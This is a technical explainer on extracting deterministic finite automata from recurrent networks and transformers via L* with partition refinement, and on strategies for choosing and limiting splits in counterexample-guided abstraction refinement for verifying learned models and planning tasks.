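A recurrent network reads a word one symbol at a time. It stores a vector of numbers h, called the hidden vector, and each symbol x changes this vector to h' = g(h, x). The network is therefore a learned dynamics model with state h, except that the next state also depends on an input. Every run starts from the same vector h₀, so runs differ only in the words read. A final layer classifies each hidden vector as accepting or rejecting, and the network accepts a word if the last vector of the run is accepting.

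A deterministic finite automaton also classifies words, using finitely many states. Each symbol moves it from one state to another, and it accepts a word if it stops in an accepting state. Weiss and colleagues look for a small automaton that classifies words as the network does. If the two agreed on every word, a verifier could check the automaton instead of the network.

### Two hypotheses about the same network

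The first hypothesis comes from L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an automaton from a teacher's answers to two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether a given word is accepted, and running the network on the word gives the answer. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is correct. If it isn't, the teacher returns a counterexample, which is a word the automaton misclassifies.

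Suppose the network accepts every word of 0s and 1s that never has two 1s in a row. L* records the answers to its membership queries in a table with beginnings of words as rows and endings as columns:

| Beginning | No ending | Ending 1 |
|---|---|---|
| empty word | accept | accept |
| 1 | accept | reject |
| 11 | reject | reject |

Two beginnings with different rows must lead to different states, because some ending is accepted after one and rejected after the other. The other beginnings that L* tries, such as 0 and 10, each repeat one of these rows, so L* proposes an automaton with three states. It always proposes the smallest automaton that fits the answers so far.

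To answer equivalence queries, the verifier builds a second hypothesis from a partition of the hidden space into cells. It starts in the cell that contains h₀. For each symbol, it applies the network to the first hidden vector that reached the cell and draws an edge to the cell that contains the result. It repeats this for every new cell, but does not follow later vectors that land in a cell it has already visited. The cells and edges form an automaton, which the verifier compares with the one from L*.

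### A clustering conflict, step by step

The verifier traverses both automata in parallel and checks each word it reaches. If the L* automaton and the network classify a word differently, the word is a counterexample, and L* has to revise that automaton.

The other kind of disagreement is a clustering conflict. The L* automaton has no redundant states, so if the two hypotheses are equivalent, each cell must match exactly one of its states. In the example, a conflict could arise as follows:

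1. The vector h₀ lies in a cell C, so the verifier matches C with the start state of the L* automaton.
2. The vectors after 0 and 00 lie in other cells, but the vector after 001 lies in C again. The L* automaton is now in the state for words that end in a single 1, so C matches two different states.
3. The verifier looks for an ending that tells these two states apart and finds 1. The L* automaton accepts the word 1 and rejects 0011. The partition gives both words the same answer, since both pass through C and then add the same symbol.
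4. The verifier runs both words through the network. If the network accepts 0011, L* was wrong, and 0011 is a counterexample. If the network accepts 1 and rejects 0011, the partition was wrong, and the verifier splits C to separate the vector after 001 from h₀.

L* had not needed to query 0011 before, so either outcome is possible. If several vectors have already reached C, the verifier tests each of them with the same ending and splits the cell only if none of these tests gives a counterexample. It returns the shortest counterexample it has found, because long ones often made the L* automaton very large without making it more accurate in general.

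Both vectors in a clustering conflict come from words that the network has read, so every split corrects a real error in the partition. In the earlier methods, by contrast, the failure-leading states of a cell are often unreachable.

### The classifier split

In an extended version of their paper with the same title, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022) say that a split should separate the new vector h from all the vectors that reached the cell before it, and must not merge cells that earlier splits separated.

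They use a support-vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. With a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, it scores a vector v by

score(v) = Σ aᵢ·exp(−γ‖v − hᵢ‖²) + b,

where the hᵢ are the example vectors. The weight aᵢ is positive for h and negative or zero for the others, and the sign of the score decides on which side v falls. Each example matters less as the distance from it grows, so the boundary can curve around h. The split adds exactly one cell, however long the vectors are.

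If the cell contains only one other vector, the two weights are equal and opposite, and b is zero. The score is zero wherever v is equally far from both examples, so the boundary is flat and lies halfway between them. In the running example, the closest reachable and failure-leading states are 1.5 and 6, so the cut is at 3.75. This is between 2 and 5.6, so one cut completes the proof. No run visits 6, so a solver would have to supply that state, as in witness splitting.

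A wide margin helps because the network is continuous, so states close to an example tend to behave like it. The boundary leaves as much room for these states as possible. The cut at 3.75 leaves a margin of 2.25 on each side. In the endless sequences of cuts, which arose because each cut left no room on one side, the edges of the two parts move by only 0.5 and 0.4.

The midpoint can still be the wrong place to cut. If the unsafe states began at 40 instead of 7, the lowest state that leads to failure would be about 15.4, and the first cut, at 8.5, would be too high. States from about 6.4 upwards would step over that cut, so the second cut would fall at 4 and complete the proof. Plain halving of the same cell would need four cuts, at 20.5, 10.75, 5.9 and 3.4.

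The classifier does not always separate h from every other vector. An RBF kernel can in principle separate any finite set of distinct vectors, but the training procedure allows some errors in exchange for a wider margin. Weiss and colleagues penalize errors heavily, and they state that h is always separated from at least one of the other vectors, so each split strictly refines the partition. Any unresolved part of the conflict may return and cause another split.

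### The deliberately coarse start

The verifier begins with the whole hidden space as one cell. With so few cells, the two hypotheses could be the same small, incorrect automaton. For example, L* may first propose a single state that accepts everything, which would match a partition with one accepting cell. Weiss and colleagues therefore give the teacher one accepted and one rejected word to check at every equivalence query, and they make the first split much more aggressive than later ones.

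For this first split, the verifier computes the mean of the vectors that conflict with h. It finds the d coordinates in which h is furthest from this mean and cuts the whole space along each one, at the midpoint between h and the mean. If h = (0.9, −0.2, 0.4) and the mean is (−0.7, −0.1, 0), the coordinates differ by 1.6, 0.1 and 0.4. With d = 2, the verifier therefore cuts the first coordinate at 0.1 and the third at 0.2, which gives four cells.

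In general there are 2^d cells. Weiss and colleagues found that values of d from about 7 to 10 (128 to 1,024 cells) worked well, and they used 10 in their experiments. This was still too coarse for one language that needs five states, where the two hypotheses agreed on an automaton with only two. A larger d would make such early agreement less likely.

### Ten states or sixty thousand

Weiss and colleagues trained nine gated recurrent unit (GRU) networks on random languages over three letters. The smallest automaton for each language had 10 states. Within 30 seconds per network, their method extracted eight automata with 10 or 11 states and one with 155. On random words of up to 1,000 letters, the automata agreed with the networks more than 99.8 per cent of the time on average. With five letters, some automata had grown to more than 100 states when time ran out, although the smallest automata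 for those languages had 5.

They compared this with fixed quantization, an older method that divides every coordinate into equal intervals before the extraction begins. With two intervals per coordinate, even the smallest networks had at least 2^50 possible cells. After 1,000 seconds the method had not finished on any network. The partial automata, which often had over 60,000 states, covered almost none of the words of length 1,000.

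The 60,000 figure mostly reflects how long the method ran. With a limit of 50 seconds, the partial automata had between about 360 and 4,600 states, and the largest networks produced the smallest automata because each step took longer to compute. The two counts also measure different things, since the 10 states belong to the L* automaton, which is minimal by construction, while the 60,000 are cells of an unfinished partition. Weiss and colleagues' own partition can have a thousand cells after the first split alone. Their method keeps the final automaton small, and the partition only has to be fine enough to produce counterexamples.

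K-means clustering, another older method, groups sampled hidden vectors around k centres, with k chosen in advance. Weiss and colleagues tried it on a GRU and a long short-term memory network (LSTM) that had learned to recognise balanced parentheses among other letters. The table shows the greatest nesting depth that each method captured correctly.

| Method | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| L* with classifier splits | 8 | 8 |
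| L* with random test words | 2 | 3 |
| k-means, up to 100 clusters | none | none |

The best k-means automata came close to depth 3 but also accepted some unbalanced words. With classifier splits, L* proposed automata for increasing depths, and each counterexample added one level. No finite automaton can handle every depth, so this loop would never end on a network that had learned the language perfectly. The GRU had not learned it perfectly, since one of the last counterexamples was an unbalanced word that it accepted, although it had made no mistakes on more than 44,000 training words.

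### Networks that learned imperfectly

A much larger comparison favours clustering. In *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) trained 3,600 networks on the Tomita languages, a standard benchmark of seven simple languages over two letters, and on Dyck languages, which consist of balanced brackets of several kinds. They extracted automata with L* and with two clustering methods, including k-means. On fully trained Tomita networks, the methods were about equally accurate, but L* sometimes produced over 200 states for a language that needs four. Clustering mostly produced fewer than 10 states. On Dyck languages and on networks they had stopped training early, clustering was also more accurate, and some L* automata did worse than guessing.

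Part of the difference comes from the set-up, because Dave and colleagues used small networks, whose hidden vectors are easier to cluster, and kept the best of five clusterings for each network. The methods also differ in that L* tries to reproduce every mistake it finds, so its automaton grows quickly if the network is erratic, whereas clustering smooths many of the mistakes away. This smoothing helps to recover the language that the network was supposed to learn, but it is a drawback for verification, where the aim is to find the mistakes. Weiss and colleagues describe an LSTM that recognised email addresses without error on its training and test words. Their method soon discovered that the network accepted "25.net", but it never found a good automaton for the network, and its 134-state proposal was hardly better than chance.

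### Flat cuts and merging

Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, replace the classifier with a formula. For two conflicting vectors h₁ and h₂, they cut along the hyperplane halfway between them,

(h₂ − h₁)·(v − (h₁ + h₂)/2) = 0.

This is the same boundary the support-vector machine finds for two examples, and it requires no training. If a vector conflicts with a whole cell, the second point is the mean of the cell's other vectors.

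They tested both rules on LSTMs and GRUs for 27 simple languages, with a limit of 10 seconds per network. The hyperplane rule reached its last split or counterexample sooner on 43 of the 54 networks. The partitions had only 2 to 17 cells, and 48 of the 54 automata agreed with their networks on 100 per cent of test words, after rounding. The clearest failure was an LSTM for the language of words whose fifth symbol from the end is 1. An automaton for this language needs 32 states to track the last five symbols. When time ran out, the partition had 17 cells, and the automaton agreed with the network on only 68 per cent of words. Starting from two to five k-means clusters instead of a single cell made little difference to the final number of cells.

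A verifier can also build the automaton by merging states instead of splitting them. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, record runs of the network and arrange them in a tree, with a box around the hidden vectors at each node. They then merge nodes that agree on acceptance and whose boxes have centres in similar directions. Their method allows real numbers as inputs, which L* in its usual form does not. On the Tomita languages, it produced automata with one to four states that matched the networks on every test word. However, the result depends on the recorded runs, and the method does not search for words that would prove a merge wrong.

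Other methods change how the verifier looks for counterexamples. In *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues ignore the hidden vectors and choose test words based on the current automaton. *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* extracts automata that give each word a number, and uses regression on the hidden vectors to decide which words to test first.

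### Transformers

A transformer can look back at the whole word at every position, so it has no hidden vector that it updates symbol by symbol. In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) instead applied the same classifier splits, including the aggressive first split, to the activations just before the output layer. They trained three small transformers on each of seven languages and recovered the correct automaton from 19 of the 21.

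These activations need not determine the transformer's later behaviour. Two words might produce the same activation vector but give different results when the same suffix is added, because the transformer also uses the earlier symbols. No split of the activation space could then separate them. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, avoid this problem by training a recurrent network to imitate the transformer and extracting the automaton from that network. The cells then describe the recurrent network, which may differ from the transformer. The automaton matched the transformer on all test words for four of the Tomita languages, and on about 76 per cent for the two that the transformer had failed to learn. Automata for poorly learned languages had around 30 states, although fewer than 10 are typically enough to recognise the languages themselves.

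### Why agreement is not a proof

The partition cannot support a safety proof, because each cell keeps only the edges of the first vector that reached it, so other edges may be missing. Suppose the running example could also start at 5.7, and the verifier first reached M at 1.5. It would record that M leads back to M and explore no further. The graph would then omit the run from 5.7, which becomes unsafe after three steps.

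Agreement was misleading in one of Adriaensen and Maene's experiments. They trained three transformers on Parity, the language of words with an odd number of 1s. The transformers were right only up to about 17 symbols on average, and near the end of 100-symbol words they did no better than guessing. Yet for two of them, the extraction stopped within a quarter of a second with the correct automaton for Parity. The two hypotheses agreed with each other and with the transformer on the short words the verifier had explored.

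Better exploration cannot fully solve the problem. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a recurrent ReLU network that assigns probabilities to words is equivalent to a given probabilistic automaton. Such a network can simulate any computer program, with one unit that stays at 0 until the program halts. Marzouk builds the network to match a one-state automaton for exactly as long as this unit stays at 0. Deciding whether the two are equivalent would therefore mean deciding whether the program ever halts, which no algorithm can do in general. Equivalence on words up to a given length is decidable, but deciding it can still take exponential time.

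The simulation needs numbers of unlimited precision. A network on a real computer has only finitely many hidden vectors, but far too many to list. For a proof, the verifier would have to bound where the network maps each whole cell, as in the earlier sections. Flat cuts would make this easier than RBF boundaries would, because they produce polyhedral cells, which the methods for ReLU networks can handle directly.

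## Choosing among valid splits and limiting how many cells they cut

Usually, any one of several cuts would remove the same spurious path. In the running example, cutting M anywhere from 1.5 to just below 6 removes the path and adds one cell, but some of these cuts end the loop while others start an endless series of cuts. With more variables, the candidate cuts also differ in how many cells they divide. The verifier therefore has to choose where to cut and how far to extend the cut.

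### Local and global cuts

A local split cuts only the failing cell, so n local splits add n cells, while n global predicates can produce up to 2^n cells. Predicates that each bound a single variable produce fewer than this maximum. With four state variables and ten bounds on each, 40 global predicates give 11^4 = 14,641 cells, whereas 40 local splits of a single starting cell give 41. The running example doesn't show this difference because its states lie on a line, where each new bound cuts only one cell.

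*New Flaw Search Strategies in CEGAR for Cartesian Abstractions* (Pozo, Torralba and Linares López, 2026) gives an example in which a truck has to take two packages from place L to place R, and 100 other places are irrelevant. This problem has about a million concrete states. If every distinction applies everywhere, an abstraction that keeps track of the truck needs 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 cells, because each package has three positions and the truck has two. With local cuts, 8 cells are enough, because the truck's position matters in only some of them.

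Local splits also reduce the number of edges to recompute. The verifier has to recompute only the edges that touch the divided cell, and a new edge can exist only where the old cell had one. Seipp and Helmert (2018) use both facts in *Counterexample-Guided Cartesian Abstraction Refinement for Classical Planning*. They also check only the variable they just cut, which works because actions in their planning problems treat each variable separately. A neural network mixes its inputs, so a verifier would have to query the network again for each possible edge. In the grid of 14,641 cells, one more global bound divides 1,331 cells, and the verifier has to recheck all their edges.

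A global predicate is better when many cells need the same cut. Suppose the verifier has already cut M into eight strips along an irrelevant coordinate y. Each strip then has its own version of the path A, M, U. The global predicate x ≤ 4 removes all eight versions in one round, while local splitting needs eight rounds to reach the same 16 cells.

### Lazy abstraction

The classic local scheme comes from Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues (2002), in *Lazy Abstraction*, who developed it for C programs. The verifier builds a tree of abstract states and gives each part of the tree its own predicates:

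1. Search forwards from the start of the program. At each node, record the position in the program and what the node's predicates say about the variables there.
2. Stop at a node if an earlier node at the same position already covers all its states.
3. If the search reaches an error, work backwards along the path. At each node, compute the states from which the rest of the path leads to the error. The first node that contains none of these states is the pivot. If there is no such node, the error is real.
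4. Take new predicates from the proof that the pivot contains no such state. Add them only from the pivot onwards and search that part of the tree again.

Henzinger and colleagues illustrate this with a function that must never acquire a lock twice in a row or release one it doesn't hold. The verifier starts by tracking only whether the function holds the lock. The proof also depends on whether `new` equals `old` in one branch of the program and on whether `got_lock` is zero in the other. The verifier adds each predicate only where the proof needs it, so it distinguishes at most four combinations at any position instead of eight.

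The scheme saves the most work when a path breaks far from the start, but it saves none in the running example. The verifier goes backwards from U and finds that M contains states that lead to failure, namely [6, 7), but A contains none. The pivot is therefore A, the root of the tree, and the verifier has to search everything again.

Henzinger and colleagues prove that lazy abstraction terminates if the program has only finitely many kinds of behaviour, in a precise sense, and the predicates do not allow an infinite chain of conditions, each weaker than the one before. The bounds x ≤ 1.5, x ≤ 1.75, x ≤ 1.875 and so on form such a chain, so the guarantee does not cover arbitrary bounds on real numbers.

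### Runtime and the number of predicates

Vinzent and colleagues use global predicates in their policy predicate abstraction, and they left lazy abstraction to future work in their 2022 paper. They measured how the number of predicates affects the time needed to build the graph by adding bounds on the variables in stages, halving the intervals between existing bounds, until every cell contained a single state.

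On two blocks tasks, the best results came with 40 and 56 per cent of the full set of predicates. With fewer predicates, the cells are large and leave many ReLU units undecided, so each query about the network takes longer. With more predicates, each query is easier, but there are many more cells to query. Finer cells also help by removing spurious edges, so the graph reachable from the start can shrink even as the number of possible cells grows.

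In both tasks, the best point was where the predicates distinguished everything except the recorded costs of moves. The 8-puzzle showed a similar pattern, and at the corresponding point the verifier proved 4,839 of 4,900 abstract start states safe. The minimum falls there partly because Vinzent and colleagues deliberately added the cost bounds last, as the least relevant to safety. If they had added these bounds first, the graph would have grown before it became precise enough for a proof.

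Medium-sized predicate sets were not the fastest on every task. On the transport task, computation was extremely slow with small sets, and its disadvantage compared with ordinary predicate abstraction faded as the sets grew. On the racing task, including the network slowed the computation for small and medium-sized sets but sped it up for larger ones, because the policy rules out many transitions. So a verifier that adds as few cells as possible may take more time overall, since it repeatedly runs queries on large cells.

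### A smaller split that leads to more cells

Choosing the smallest split in each round can also make the final abstraction larger. Suppose the failing cell is a table of states with eight columns and three rows. Four other cells lead into it, one to the middle row of each odd-numbered column. The states that lead to failure are in the top and bottom rows of the even-numbered columns. No state in the table steps to another state in the table.

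The first spurious path enters at column 1. The verifier can cut off this column, which gives two cells, or isolate the middle row, which gives three cells and removes all four paths. If it cuts off column 1, the next path enters at column 3, between two columns that contain failure-leading states. Removing this path takes two more cuts, whether by row or by column.

| Splits | Cells after path 1 | After path 2 | After path 3 | After path 4 |
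|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle row at once | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Column 1, then middle row | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Columns every time | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

The last two rows of the table both use a smallest possible split in every round. Finding the coarsest split for one path is NP-hard in general, and here even solving that problem exactly would give a larger abstraction than necessary.

Manevich, Field and colleagues (2016), in *Abstract Counterexample-based Refinement for Powerset Domains*, study this problem for program analysis. They rank refinements by how little each adds to the abstraction, by where along the path it changes the abstraction, and by how weak the resulting conditions are. Choosing the best refinement for each path is guaranteed to produce the best abstraction overall under only one of these three orderings.

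One of their examples is a program that sets x to 0, adds 1 three times and then checks that x is below 10. The existing abstraction is too coarse to prove this, but adding either of two sets of three conditions repairs it. One set fixes exact values, such as x = 2 and x = 3, and the other uses the bounds x < 8, x < 9 and x < 10. The bounds generalise better because they would still work if x could start anywhere from 0 to 6, while the exact values would cover only the run from 0.

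Weak conditions are not always better, however, as the endless sequence of cuts from 6 towards 5.6 showed.

### Short predicates and the number of rounds

The verifier can instead prefer short predicates. This limits the number of rounds if the verifier can always find a smallest set of predicates that refutes the current path. Let s be the size, counting every symbol and digit, of the smallest set that proves the whole model safe. The verifier never needs a larger set, and the number of sets of size at most s is at most exponential in s. As with predicate languages that grow in levels, every new path requires a new set, so the loop ends after at most exponentially many rounds, provided that false edges do not bring back refuted paths. The argument also works if the verifier's sets are only slightly larger than the smallest ones.

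For a single loop, such as the repeated application of f in a learned dynamics model, the number of rounds grows only in proportion to the size s of the predicate set, instead of exponentially. Suppose each counterexample consists of all runs of up to k steps, and the refutation assigns one condition to each step. A set of size s contains at most s predicates, so together with "true" and "false" there are at most s + 2 conditions. If k is at least s + 3, two steps i and j, with i before j, must have the same condition. The condition for step i + 1 then already covers whatever follows step j. The conditions up to step j, joined by "or", therefore form an inductive set, which completes the proof.

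This explains why short predicates help in the running example. The bounds 2 − 2^(−n) in the endless sequence need more digits as n grows, while the whole-number bounds that succeed need only one.

For neural networks, such short refutations are hard to find, because searching for the shortest one is harder than finding any refutation. The bound also limits only the number of rounds, not the number of cells. With s = 10, a dozen rounds could add more than 100 global predicates, enough for an enormous number of cells.

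### Choosing among several reasons

A path can be impossible for more than one reason, and the reason the solver finds determines the split. Suppose the running example also has a step counter n, which starts at 0 and increases by 1 at each step, and that states with x ≥ 7 are unsafe only if n ≥ 10. The path A, M, U is now impossible both because n is only 2 at the end and because x is below 7.

If the solver uses the counter, the verifier may add the predicate n ≤ 1. The next spurious path is one step longer and leads to n ≤ 2, and so on up to n ≤ 8. After these eight cuts, both the reachable states and the states that lead to failure include some with n = 9, so the counter can't separate them. The verifier then has to cut x, and because the predicate x ≤ 4 is global, it splits all nine pieces of M, making 18. If the verifier had used x ≤ 4 at the start, M would have only two pieces.

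*Sliced Path Prefixes* (Beyer, Löwe and Wendler, 2015) generates several refinements from one path so that the verifier can choose among them. The verifier follows the path until a condition becomes impossible and stores the path up to that point. It then deletes that condition and continues to the next impossible one. Each stored path has its own interpolants. In the example, the verifier first finds that n ≥ 10 is impossible. After deleting this condition, it finds that x ≥ 7 is also impossible, and this second refutation must use x.

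*Domain-Type-Guided Refinement Selection* (2015) proposes choosing among interpolants by the types of their variables. For example, the verifier can avoid interpolants that contain loop counters or prefer ones that resemble likely loop invariants. This made the program verifier CPAchecker significantly more effective and efficient. *Refinement Selection* (2015) reports significant improvements for two kinds of analysis, one that uses predicates and one that tracks the values of individual variables. It also describes combining the two and having the verifier choose which one to refine. A verifier for learned dynamics has a similar choice between splitting a cell and tightening the bounds on the network.

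### Split selectors in planning

The largest comparisons of selection rules come from classical planning, where the task is to find the sequence of actions with the lowest total weight from an initial state to a goal. The planner builds an abstraction with CEGAR, using the goal in place of the unsafe states. If the shortest path in the abstract graph fails in the concrete problem, the planner splits the cell where it fails. An unfinished abstraction is still useful, because distances in the graph never exceed the true distances and can guide an ordinary search.

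The cells in Seipp and Helmert's method are Cartesian, meaning each cell allows a set of values for every variable and contains all their combinations. The planner compares the state s it has reached with the set c of states in the same cell from which the path could continue. It chooses a variable whose value in s does not occur in c and divides that variable's values. Values that occur in neither s nor c go into the same cell as s. This rule is the opposite of the original CEGAR heuristic and would put the first cut of the running example at 6.

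If several variables are suitable, the planner cuts the one whose range it has already reduced most in that cell. In preliminary tests, this "max-refined" rule clearly outperformed both a random choice and the opposite rule. Seipp and Helmert also tried choosing the variable with the value that seemed hardest to reach. With one abstraction per task, this rule and max-refined each solved 682 of 1,667 tasks. When the planner combined several abstractions, the hardest-to-reach rule solved 16 to 40 more tasks than max-refined.

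*New Refinement Strategies for Cartesian Abstractions* (Speck and Seipp, 2022) also varied which cell to split. Speck and Seipp tested their strategies on 1,827 tasks from 65 planning domains, with up to 15 minutes for refinement and 30 minutes in total. Most of the strategies follow all the optimal abstract paths in the concrete problem and collect every failure before choosing one. The "cover" rule then makes the cut that repairs the most failures in the chosen cell.

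| Failure to repair | Rule for the cut | Solved during refinement | Solved in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First failure on any cheapest path | max-refined | 499 | 802 |
| Furthest from the goal | max-refined | 345 | 780 |
| Nearest to the goal | max-refined | 382 | 792 |
| Nearest to the goal | cover | 393 | 797 |
| All, starting nearest to the goal | cover | 534 | 812 |

Collecting every failure takes too long if the planner repairs only one before starting again. Repairing them in a batch spreads the time spent collecting them over many splits, and the resulting abstractions were often more than ten times smaller. Changing the rule for the cut made less difference. With the nearest failure, the cover rule solved only 11 more tasks during refinement than the max-refined rule. Speck and Seipp conclude that which state to split matters more than how to split it, at least for finding solutions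 quickly.

A poor choice of failure can provably make the abstraction arbitrarily larger. In one example, a cell contains n + 1 states, only one of which leads to the goal. With three cells, the graph already contains a path that works in the concrete problem. A planner that examines all optimal paths finds it immediately. A planner that picks an arbitrary path may separate the other states one by one and end with n + 3 cells.

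This result also applies to finding real failures in an unsafe model, but not to proving a safe model safe. Like a planner, a search for failures can stop once it finds one suitable path, whereas a safety proof has to exclude every path to failure.

The cover rule looks more useful for safety proofs. In the table with eight columns, a verifier that analyzed all four paths together could find that isolating the middle row removes them all. Collecting many failures should be fairly quick, because simulating a learned model takes little time compared with bounding it over a cell. But a learned model usually has infinitely many initial states, whereas a planning task has only one, so the verifier could only sample the failures.

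The max-refined rule is riskier with continuous variables. Suppose the running example has an irrelevant coordinate y that never changes, and the verifier happens to cut y first. Every piece still contains reachable and failure-leading states with different values of y, so the rule would keep choosing y, possibly forever, although one cut along x would complete the proof. In planning, y has finitely many values, so the cuts along it would eventually end. Cutting the longest relative edge, as in halving, avoids this problem.

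Pozo and colleagues add further choices by looking for failures elsewhere on the path. In their delivery problem, an abstraction that ignores the truck's position allows the plan "pick up the first package, pick up the second, drop the first at R". Working forwards, the planner finds that the truck does not start at L. Working backwards from the goal, it finds that the second package is still in the truck. It also finds, in the middle of the plan, that the truck never drives from L to R. Each failure suggests a different split. In their experiments, the choice strongly affected the quality of the abstraction, but no strategy was best in every domain.

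### Removing predicates and merging cells

A verifier can also remove unnecessary predicates before it divides any cells. Manevich and colleagues describe an algorithm by Ball and colleagues that finds predicates that eliminate the spurious path, then tries to drop the redundant ones. In the whole-number example, witness splitting added two predicates, but the verifier could drop y ≥ 14 because x ≥ 65 separates the two states by itself.

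A completed safety proof can always be expressed with two cells. The verifier can merge all cells reachable from the initial ones into one cell and everything else into another. No edge leads from the first cell to the second, so the first is an inductive set. This makes the result simpler to state, although the merged cell may have a complicated shape, and it doesn't reduce the time needed to find the proof. Merging cells during the loop is riskier because it can bring back a spurious path that an earlier split removed.

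When the number of variables is the main problem, the verifier can try to divide the system itself. Meyer and Dimarogonas (2017), in *Compositional abstraction refinement for control synthesis*, build a separate abstraction for each part of a system and treat the other parts as bounded disturbances. Their example is regulating the temperatures of eight rooms in a building. With ten intervals per room, a single grid would have 100 million cells, while eight abstractions of three rooms each would have 8,000 in total. The guarantee for each part holds only if the other parts follow their specified sequences of cells, which Meyer and Dimarogonas can ensure because they design the controllers. For an already trained network, the verifier would have to prove these assumptions, and they may be too weak to be useful if every output depends strongly on every variable.
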